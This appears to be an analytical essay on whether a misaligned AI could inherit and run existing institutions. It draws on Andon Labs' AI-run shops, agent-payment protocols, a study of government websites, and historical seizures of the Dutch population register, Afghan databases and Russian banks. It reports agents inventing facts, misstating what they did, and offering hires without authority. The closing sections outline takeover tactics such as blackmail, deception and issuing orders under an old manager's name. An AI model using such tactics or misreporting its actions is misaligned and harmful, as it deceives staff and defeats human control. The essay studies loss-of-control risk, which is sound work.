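Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, its San Francisco shop, and obtained the permits. It then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access. SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, says that Luna runs on Claude, while OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists models from both Anthropic and Google.

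Luna's choice of stock was odd. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes four copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles and no price tags. Customers pick up a telephone to tell Luna what they are buying. When SFGate's reporter asked for a soda called Olipop, Luna took this as a request for lollipops and apologised that the shop didn't sell them.

By mid-September, five months after the opening, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000 budget. Sales were far below the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. If Luna pays the rent from its budget, the $37,500 rent for those five months accounts for most of the loss. If Andon Labs pays it separately, the shop's total loss is about $77,500.

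Mona, the Stockholm café's manager, runs on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of $21,000. Citing the Associated Press, Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. In less than a month, the café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hoped that much of that spending was the one-off cost of opening.

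A few days later, PYMNTS published a more favourable report, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as customers spent, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). One likely explanation is that people came to see the AI and had no reason to return. *On Running a Real Business*, an essay in Luna's name from 13 days after Andon Market opened, had already conceded that novelty would bring customers in only once.

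Neither shop can be compared with a similar one run by a human, so it is hard to say how badly the agents did. New shops often lose money, and a café with nine customers a day could not pay a human manager's wages either. It is also unclear how much Andon Labs needs the shops to succeed. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise the start-up, which it can do while losing money. Both shops stayed open for months, but this is therefore weak evidence that an agent can keep a business going.

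For the inheritance argument, the first weeks in Stockholm matter more than the café's finances. Mona dealt with utilities, wholesalers and a permit office, none of which had prepared for an AI customer. But companies make it easy to open an account because they want customers, while running the café afterwards required Mona to remember what it had in stock.

### Why the agents made mistakes

Some errors came from missing data. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), quoting Andon Labs, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Perhaps nobody had given Mona a list of the kitchen equipment. Claudius lost money on metal cubes at least partly because its inventory list did not yet always show what it had paid.

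In other cases the data existed but the agent had forgotten it. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was Mona's context window, because Mona forgets an order once the record of it drops out. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it. More sensors in the shop would not have prevented either lapse.

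Poor judgement explains a third group of mistakes. A customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It had the information it needed to recognise the bargain and didn't. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

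Mona's mistake with the eggs started with missing data, but its response showed poor judgement. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also tried to stop fresh tomatoes going to waste by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

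The agents also made things up. For a time, Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It also described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. According to the OECD entry, which is itself an AI-generated summary, Luna made false statements about what it had done in the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. False information like this does more damage than missing information, because the agent may act on it or store it in its notes as fact.

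Better records would have prevented the first group of mistakes, and better memory might have prevented the second. The other mistakes depend on the model. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad decisions happened because its training to be helpful made it too accommodating. A misaligned AI might not have that weakness, so Claudius's generosity is a poor guide to how a hostile agent would bargain.

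### Who really runs the shop

People still do all the physical work in both shops. Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost felt he was running the store while an AI kept a checklist, according to Slashdot. He sometimes ignores requests from Luna, the AI, to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster in photographs. Carson nevertheless called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

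Amazon's pickers have much less freedom than Carson to overrule their software. Carson can overrule Luna partly because he can see the whole shop, whereas a picker can't know where the toothpaste is without the software. If Luna disappeared, Carson could probably put price tags on the candles and carry on.

Luna also depends on Andon Labs, which holds the lease. SFGate reports that people still have to approve Luna's decisions. Andon Labs could stop Luna from running the shop by cancelling one credit card. A hostile AI would need someone to sign contracts for it, and that person could withdraw unless the AI had deceived or threatened them.

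### Software built for agents

Luna told Sherwood News that it handles hiring, procurement and pricing. Jobs like these can involve several programs, and connecting a model to each one takes some programming. If every model needed its own connection to every program, 4 models and 50 programs would need 200 connections. With a common protocol, each model and each program needs only one connection, for a total of 54.

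The best-known protocol of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. A company that wants agents to use its software publishes a list of actions, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund", and the information each one requires. The model picks an action and fills in the details, and the company's software checks the request and carries it out. This extends premise 2, because firms are now making their software operable by AI in particular. The company chooses which actions to list, so it can let an agent look up orders without letting it issue refunds.

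In September 2026 Anthropic released free starter code for agents that help shoppers and agents that help merchants (Easton, *Anthropic gives retailers blueprint for AI shopping agents*). Two weeks later WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, had adapted the code to its own system. Banerjee (2026), in *Running the Claude Commerce Agent on WooCommerce*, says this version is for experiments and has no official support, and that merchants should stay in charge of their catalogue and payments. Andon Labs now offers Pion, the platform behind its own shops, as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone, banking and a browser. These products are evidence of what companies expect to sell, but we can infer little from them about how many shops will let an agent make decisions.

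Payments are harder to hand over to an agent than data, because a seller may not know whether the person whose money is being spent agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, is meant to solve this with a digitally signed record of what the buyer authorised. Andon Labs uses a simpler solution, trusting its agent Luna with a credit card and a limited sum. Claudius could take money from customers but couldn't pay suppliers. That restriction works only if the agent can't get another way to pay.

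Agents can also hire people for physical errands. On the website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, people offer their time and agents can book them through MCP. The number of sign-ups does not measure how many errands agents have paid for. Mona found its baristas through LinkedIn, so an agent can hire staff without a special service. On either site, an agent would still have to describe the job well enough for a stranger to do it.

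### Reading a government website and using it

Governments have less reason than businesses to make their services easy for AI agents to use, because businesses want the customers who send them. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) compares how well AI can read about public services in 166 countries with how well it can reach those services, which is close to the distinction between legibility and operability.

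In the reading test, four AI models answered questions about 20 services, such as renewing a driving licence or filing taxes, in conversations of three questions each. Other AI models marked the answers out of 10, mainly for detail and for whether an official source supported them. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, which would have meant verifying the rules for 20 services in 166 countries.

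In the other test, agents had to find out how to obtain a birth certificate. Some read each web page's code, while others looked at screenshots and clicked buttons. The agents stopped where the site asked for a login or other personal credentials, so a high score means that an agent could reach the service, not necessarily that it could have completed an application.

The difference between the two results is

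gap = C − (D + V) / 2,

where C is the score for answering questions, D the score for agents that read code and V the score for agents that looked at the screen. The average gap was 2.37 points, and it was positive in all 166 countries. The overall score, the mean of C, D and V, averaged 6.24. Together these figures imply that AI scored about 7.8 for reading and 5.5 for reaching.

The same calculation for single countries shows that AI can be much better at describing a country's services than at reaching them. Saudi Arabia scored about 8.7 for description, almost the same as Estonia's 8.8, but it scored only about 3.6 for reach, compared with Estonia's 7.9.

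A model can describe a government service without opening the government's website, because it may have read about the service elsewhere. An agent that wants to use the service has to get through the site, where unstable links, pages built in the browser, or checks against automated visitors may stop it. Countries whose main language is more common on the web tended to score higher for reading. National wealth was almost uncorrelated with the gap between reading and use (the rank correlation was −0.09), and Jordan and colleagues conclude that governments at any income level could narrow the gap by building their sites differently.

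The exact size of the gap means little, since the tests had different tasks and marking schemes. The agents also scored the websites themselves, with another model checking their logs. In early trials, before the researchers required better evidence, the agents gave sites 9 or 10 out of 10 even after serious trouble navigating them. All the agents that read code connected from one region in the United States, so a site that treats foreign visitors differently may have scored worse than it would have with an agent in its own country.

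RADAR also measured whether sites had interfaces made for machines, and most countries scored zero. The agents got as far as they did using pages designed for people. If a site rejected automated visitors, the agents recorded it as blocked and did not try to get around the block. Some of the low scores therefore reflect blocks that a hostile agent might try to bypass.

### What an AI can do and what it may do

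*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in its surroundings that let it affect the world. Permissions are the authorisations people give it to use them. A credit card with a $10,000 limit is an affordance, and an instruction to spend no more than $500 without asking restricts the AI's permissions.

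Claudius had no tool for paying suppliers, so it could not spend money that way. But it could message anyone in the office. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. The missing tool would also have stopped an agent that ignored objections, whereas the reminder worked only because Claudius heeded it.

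Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research recommend first asking whether an AI needs an affordance at all, then considering every action the affordance would make possible. Claudius's browser was meant for checking prices and deliveries, but a browser can also fill in forms and open accounts. Stix and colleagues would then give the AI only the permissions its task requires. They also warn that a more advanced AI might persuade badly informed users to grant it more permissions.

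Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to increase AI systems' access until they have, or could get, enough to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. This "state of vulnerability" resembles what the inheritance argument predicts. It doesn't require misalignment, because an AI with good goals could still malfunction. They don't estimate how likely any particular disaster is.

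Limiting permissions does not address the other route in premise 4 of the inheritance argument, in which a misaligned AI breaks in. Andon Labs gave Mona and Luna their access. A list of the systems that people have opened to AI would not include a government data portal that an agent had broken into. Stix and colleagues would probably class a break-in that did little damage as a "deviation", their mildest category, which covers harm that is relatively easy to contain. Even after copying the portal's data, the agent would still be far from running the service behind it.

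## Registers and banks that passed to new rulers

People who seize power usually want to use the records and institutions they find, so some historical cases test premise 3, that someone other than a system's builder can use it. The Germans took over the Dutch population register in 1940, the Taliban took over Afghan databases in 2021, and the Bolsheviks took over Russia's banks in 1917. A new ruler can use a register by reading it, but can use a bank only if somebody pays out the money.

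### The Dutch population register

Before the war, Dutch municipalities kept a register of their inhabitants for ordinary administration. Dutch society was split along religious lines, and the register recorded each person's religion. *Afrekening met de ‘Nederlandse paradox’ in de Holocaust*, an opinion piece in Wynia's Week, puts the number of denominations in the register at 35.

The Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, so a record of religion was not enough to identify them. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the German administration of the Netherlands, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone is known to have refused (Croes, 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*). The people who registered had no idea what lay ahead, as Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* points out. Officials added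 the answers of 160,820 people to the population register and put a tab marked "J" or "B" on each person's card to make it easier to find. The Nazis counted about 140,000 of them as Jews.

Municipalities sent the forms to the national inspectorate of population registers in The Hague, which used them to make a separate card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that selected people for deportation. The Jewish Council in Amsterdam had to supply 25 typists, but the work still took months. An occupation-era report reproduced by Lernen aus der Geschichte recommends the central index to every branch of the administration, the police and the courts. Without waiting for the index, the German security police ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists of Jewish inhabitants during 1941, and demanded new ones in 1942. Trains began leaving for the death camps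 in July 1942.

The Germans therefore inherited a working register and the staff who ran it, but not the information they most wanted. To get that, they needed Dutch officials to do the paperwork and Jews to answer truthfully. According to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, the Germans left daily administration in the Netherlands, Belgium and France to local civil servants wherever they could.

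### Attacks on the register

Officials could expose a resistance group's forged identity cards by checking them against the population register. On the night of 27 March 1943, a group around the artist Willem Arondéus attacked the Amsterdam registry. Part of the building burned down, but only 15 percent of the data was completely lost, according to Anne Frank House's *The resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. The disorder probably helped more than the fire, because the archive was unusable for a long time and officials in contact with the resistance used the confusion to slip in false entries. Someone betrayed the attackers, and the Germans executed 12 people, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*.

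The inspectorate in The Hague still held copies of the identity card data. TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp* quotes a telegram from December 1943 in which the resistance, unable to destroy the copies itself, asked for the Royal Air Force to bomb the building. Six aircraft bombed it in April 1944. The raid killed 59 employees, some of whom had been sabotaging the register, but it made forging cards and looking after people in hiding much easier, according to Anne Frank House.

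By then, the Germans had already deported and killed most of their Jewish victims from the Netherlands. The attacks helped people still in hiding, but they came two years too late for those who had been on the lists in 1942.

### Why more Jews died in the Netherlands

About 73 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands did not survive the occupation, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The historian Hans Blom particularly emphasizes the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, including its almost complete register and hard-to-forge identity cards. He also points to the strength of the SS in the German administration and to the country's geography, since it had no large forests to hide in and was bordered by Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea.

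Croes and Peter Tammes tested explanations like these by comparing places within the Netherlands. They checked lists of Jewish inhabitants from 306 municipalities against a memorial book of the dead. The survival rate was 25 percent in Amsterdam, 46 percent in the city of Utrecht and 52 percent in Enschede, but only 12 percent in Winschoten. Every municipality had registered Jews in the same way, so registration can't explain these differences. Croes concludes that it can't explain the low national rate either.

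This goes too far, because if every town had the same register, comparing towns can't show how many people would have survived without one. Croes's claim that registration could make persecution easier but did not guarantee its success is better supported.

Survival depended heavily on who was using the register and what people did to evade it. In the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish inhabitants, fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German, but pro-German mayors made no measurable difference. More Jews survived where there were more Catholics or more Jews who had converted to Christianity.

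A register also gives only the address where someone is supposed to live. From September 1942, about half the Jews in Amsterdam who were told to report for transport did not go, so the Germans had to look for them at home. At least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding. To find them, the Germans needed informers, police and bounty hunters. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis in Amsterdam caught about 8,370 Jews for money, though not all had been hiding. In the province of Utrecht, Dutch detectives worked with little supervision and let many people go, sometimes for a bribe, and about half the Jews there survived.

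Croes thinks this hunt deserves more attention as a cause. He estimates that at least 12,000 Jews were caught in hiding in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where about as many had hidden. The figures are rough, partly because the persecutors kept poor arrest records. In Rotterdam they caught at least 897 Jews in hiding, but the Westerbork transit camp registered only 285 people from the city as punishment cases, the category that was supposed to include Jews caught in hiding.

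### Afghan databases after August 2021

Foreign governments helped to build digital identity and payroll systems in Afghanistan, some for the Afghan government and others for their own use. These systems were still in place when the Taliban returned to power in August 2021. They hold iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, occupations, home addresses and the names of relatives, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. The addresses and relatives' names are probably more useful than fingerprints for finding a former official in hiding, because a fingerprint can only identify someone who is already present, such as at a checkpoint.

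It is less clear what data the Taliban can read. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reports that Human Rights Watch had confirmed that the Taliban controlled government and supreme court payroll data, and biometric systems covering the police, the army and people who had worked with foreign governments and aid agencies. But Inverse's *Taliban utilizes leftover biometric data to monitor Afghans*, citing the same research, says they may not have had access to the system used to pay soldiers and police. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* makes the same point about their access to data in general. Nationality For All's *Afghanistan* says the Taliban have very likely breached a biometric system with data on people who worked with the US government, but that there is no concrete evidence of it. The word "control"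 may cause some of the confusion, since someone can control a building full of servers without having the passwords.

The evidence that the Taliban have used the data is weaker still. Human Rights Watch says only that they "may have already used the data in some cases". Privacy International's *Afghanistan* describes local press reports from 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters stopped buses, scanned passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. If the reports are right, the Taliban were using somebody's biometric data when they did not govern the country, but nobody has established where they got it.

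The databases may still be harmful. People in hiding have good reason not to talk to investigators, and someone who is arrested may never learn whether they were found through a database or a neighbour. But the Afghan case, often the first example people think of, is weaker evidence for premise 3 than the Dutch one. It is also unclear whose help the Taliban needed to get into the systems, if they got in at all.

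People have mostly resisted by staying out of the records. Some Afghans hide or keep moving, and one man told Context that he had never applied for the electronic identity card because he feared the data would end up in the wrong hands. When the Taliban took over, campaigners called for the data to be erased. Erasing a database is easier than burning a registry, but someone with access has to erase every copy in time.

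### Lenin's "ready-made" banks

A few weeks before the Bolsheviks seized power, Lenin (1917) argued in *Can the Bolsheviks Retain State Power?* that the workers should destroy the old state's army, police and bureaucracy but keep the banks and business syndicates. These already did an enormous amount of accounting, which a socialist economy would need. He wanted the workers to take the big banks "ready-made" from capitalism and merge them into a single state bank with branches in every rural district and factory. He expected this bank to make up as much as nine-tenths of the socialist apparatus.

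He expected to do this "by a single decree". He thought most bank employees would accept the change because they lived much like workers, so only a few senior officials would need to be forced. He also thought capitalism had simplified bookkeeping so much that any literate person could do it. This is an early form of the inheritance argument, with a revolutionary party in place of the AI.

The State Bank, Russia's central bank, was the first test. Armed sailors were guarding it within hours of the revolution, but its staff refused to recognise the new government or to hand over the ten million roubles it asked for, saying that the bank's rules required an order from the Treasury. The finance commissar, Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, came for the money with soldiers and sailors, but had to withdraw them because the guards and junior employees, who had been on his side, feared the bank would be looted.

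The government then put the Bolshevik economist Valerian Obolensky in charge. His account, *How We Got Control of the State Bank* (Obolenskii-Osinskii, 1918), says he arrived in late November with a decree to get round the rule about the Treasury. Two senior officials who had recommended this plan the day before refused to carry it out. The next morning all but four or five of the officials were on strike. Accountants and messengers had come in, but the accountants couldn't work without their superiors.

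Obolenskii-Osinskii's group included people who had studied banking and, a little later, people who had worked in private banks. None of them knew the State Bank's procedures, or even how many vaults and keys it had. He compares walking through its corridors to entering a virgin forest. The group asked workers' organisations and hospital insurance boards to lend them bookkeepers. They had the men who kept the keys brought in under guard, and threatened to arrest them if they didn't hand over the keys. Some of these men then agreed to work for the new government and were a great help.

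Even after they had the keys, the Bolsheviks were careful not to just take the money. Some of the accountants were working only because they saw the bank as a public service, like the water supply, and might have gone on strike if the withdrawal looked like robbery. So the new managers had them count out five million roubles and enter the payment in the ledger, though two dozen armed soldiers came in before they had finished. The managers then invited the accountants to elect two cashiers to check how the money was spent. All this happened less than a week after the manager's dismissal.

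### The strike in the private banks

Taking over the private banks was more work. The American journalist John Reed wrote that when Bolshevik commissars came in, clerks hid the books, took the funds and left (Marxists Internet Archive). On 27 December 1917 armed detachments occupied 28 private banks in Petrograd. Ratkovsky (2025) reports in *Вячеслав Рудольфович Менжинский и национализация частных банков в Петрограде в 1917 году* that the city's telephones were cut off so that the bankers couldn't warn one another, and that several directors were arrested. That evening the Central Executive Committee (1917) declared banking a state monopoly.

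By then Lenin had stopped claiming that anyone literate could do the work. In his *Speech On The Nationalisation Of The Banks* (1917), he admitted that none of the Bolsheviks, not even the trained economists, would undertake the nationalisation. They would invite specialists, but only once they had the keys.

The seizure took a day, but the bank employees went on strike. *Из истории национализации банков (1917—1918 гг.)* (Laverychev, 2025), a reprinted Soviet-era article that treats the strikers as saboteurs, gives the fullest figures. At first, only a few dozen of Moscow's more than 6,000 bank employees stayed at work. In January the strikers offered to return if they could run the technical side of banking and leave policy to the government. The government refused and would only take people back one at a time. In March and early April, 3,500 former employees in Moscow applied, and a commission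 accepted 30 percent, or about 1,050.

Meanwhile, the new managers were moving the current accounts of Moscow's private banks into one office. At first it could serve only 200 customers a day, and people who got in might wait for hours. The queues lasted until May. The office eventually held 175,000 accounts, and staff had to copy all of them into new books. Merging the banks' balance sheets took until the end of 1918 or early 1919.

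The managers also needed the bankers. In spring 1918 Lenin's *Theses on Banking Policy* (1926) called for the former staff of each private bank to put its books in order, and for inviting as many experienced people as possible to help. In April the government held a conference to plan the rest of the nationalisation. The participants included Epshtein of the Azov-Don Bank and Sollogub of the Volga-Kama Bank, both of whom the government had arrested in December. Sollogub proposed letting the old private banks reopen temporarily, but dropped the idea when it proved impossible.

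The depositors were harder to win back. From January to April 1918 the Moscow office paid out 819 million roubles and took in 402 million, only 33 million of it in cash. Laverychev blames capitalists who did not want to support the new government. But ordinary caution would have had the same effect, since few people would deposit cash in a bank that soldiers had recently occupied and that limited withdrawals.

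Lenin was therefore wrong about the employees' loyalty and mostly wrong about how easy the work was. Bookkeepers from insurance boards could help get cash out of a vault in a week, but the private banks took months to work normally. But he was right that the banks could serve a government their owners hated. Strikes could only delay this, because the strikers needed wages and the government could wait.

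Some opponents also held back for fear of hurting the public. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Strike of State Employees*, the railway workers' union refused to take orders from the Bolsheviks and considered a strike, but decided against it because it would have disrupted the food supply. People who wanted to shut down an AI that ran the railways would face a similar choice.

### Walmart in place of the banks

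*The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, updates Lenin's argument, claiming that the world's biggest corporations are laying the foundation for socialism. Walmart's managers plan what goes where on the scale of a national economy, rather than having its warehouses, lorries and shops trade with one another at market prices. Phillips and Rozworski contrast this with Sears, an American retailer whose chairman, Eddie Lampert, made its departments compete with one another. Sears went bankrupt in 2018. They conclude that large-scale planning works and could serve other goals. They don't think a change of owner would be enough (one chapter is called "Nationalization Is Not Enough") and want planning to be democratic as well.

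Critics who follow Hayek reply that Walmart plans its own operations but does so within a market. It knows what a lorry or a tin of beans costs because other firms compete to sell them, and it would lose this knowledge if it absorbed all of those firms. This is a good objection to planning a whole economy, but it is much weaker against an AI that took over one company and left the surrounding market alone. The objection would become stronger as the AI took over more of that company's suppliers.

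Jasper Bernes objected to similar hopes from the left in 2013. He argued that global supply chains exist largely to exploit wage differences between countries, so workers who seized them would have little use for much of what those chains do. An AI indifferent to wages and working conditions might not have that problem.

Neither objection deals with what happened in Petrograd, where the State Bank was useful to its new owners but the people who knew how to run it walked out. Walmart has put much more of its know-how into software, so a walkout by its planners might matter less, but its lorry drivers and shelf stackers could still go on strike.

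### Soldiers, clerks and reading

The Germans and the Bolsheviks could use force. Jews who refused to report for transport risked being sent to the Mauthausen concentration camp, and the State Bank's key holders gave up their keys when threatened with arrest. An AI that had only broken into a computer system could not arrest people, though it might bribe, blackmail or deceive them. It would also have no bookkeepers to borrow or loyal party members to put in charge.

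On the other hand, an AI could read far more. Twenty-five typists and the inspectorate's own staff took months to make a card index of 140,000 people, and a computer can sort a digital register of that size in seconds. The Bolsheviks knew banking from books but didn't know how this bank worked. A modern bank records much of how it works in manuals, emails and software, and an AI with access could study all of it before giving its first order.

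A misaligned AI might also be able to hide who was giving the order. The clerks in Petrograd went on strike because they knew who had taken over. If instructions had arrived under the old manager's name, many would presumably have carried on as usual. This would have worked only for ordinary requests, though. The State Bank's staff cited a missing Treasury order when they refused to pay, and a careful clerk might have required one even when the request came from their own manager.

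The Bolsheviks could also tolerate months of queues, because the country could function for a while with badly run banks. An AI that took over a power grid and lost the staff would have much less time to learn how to run it.
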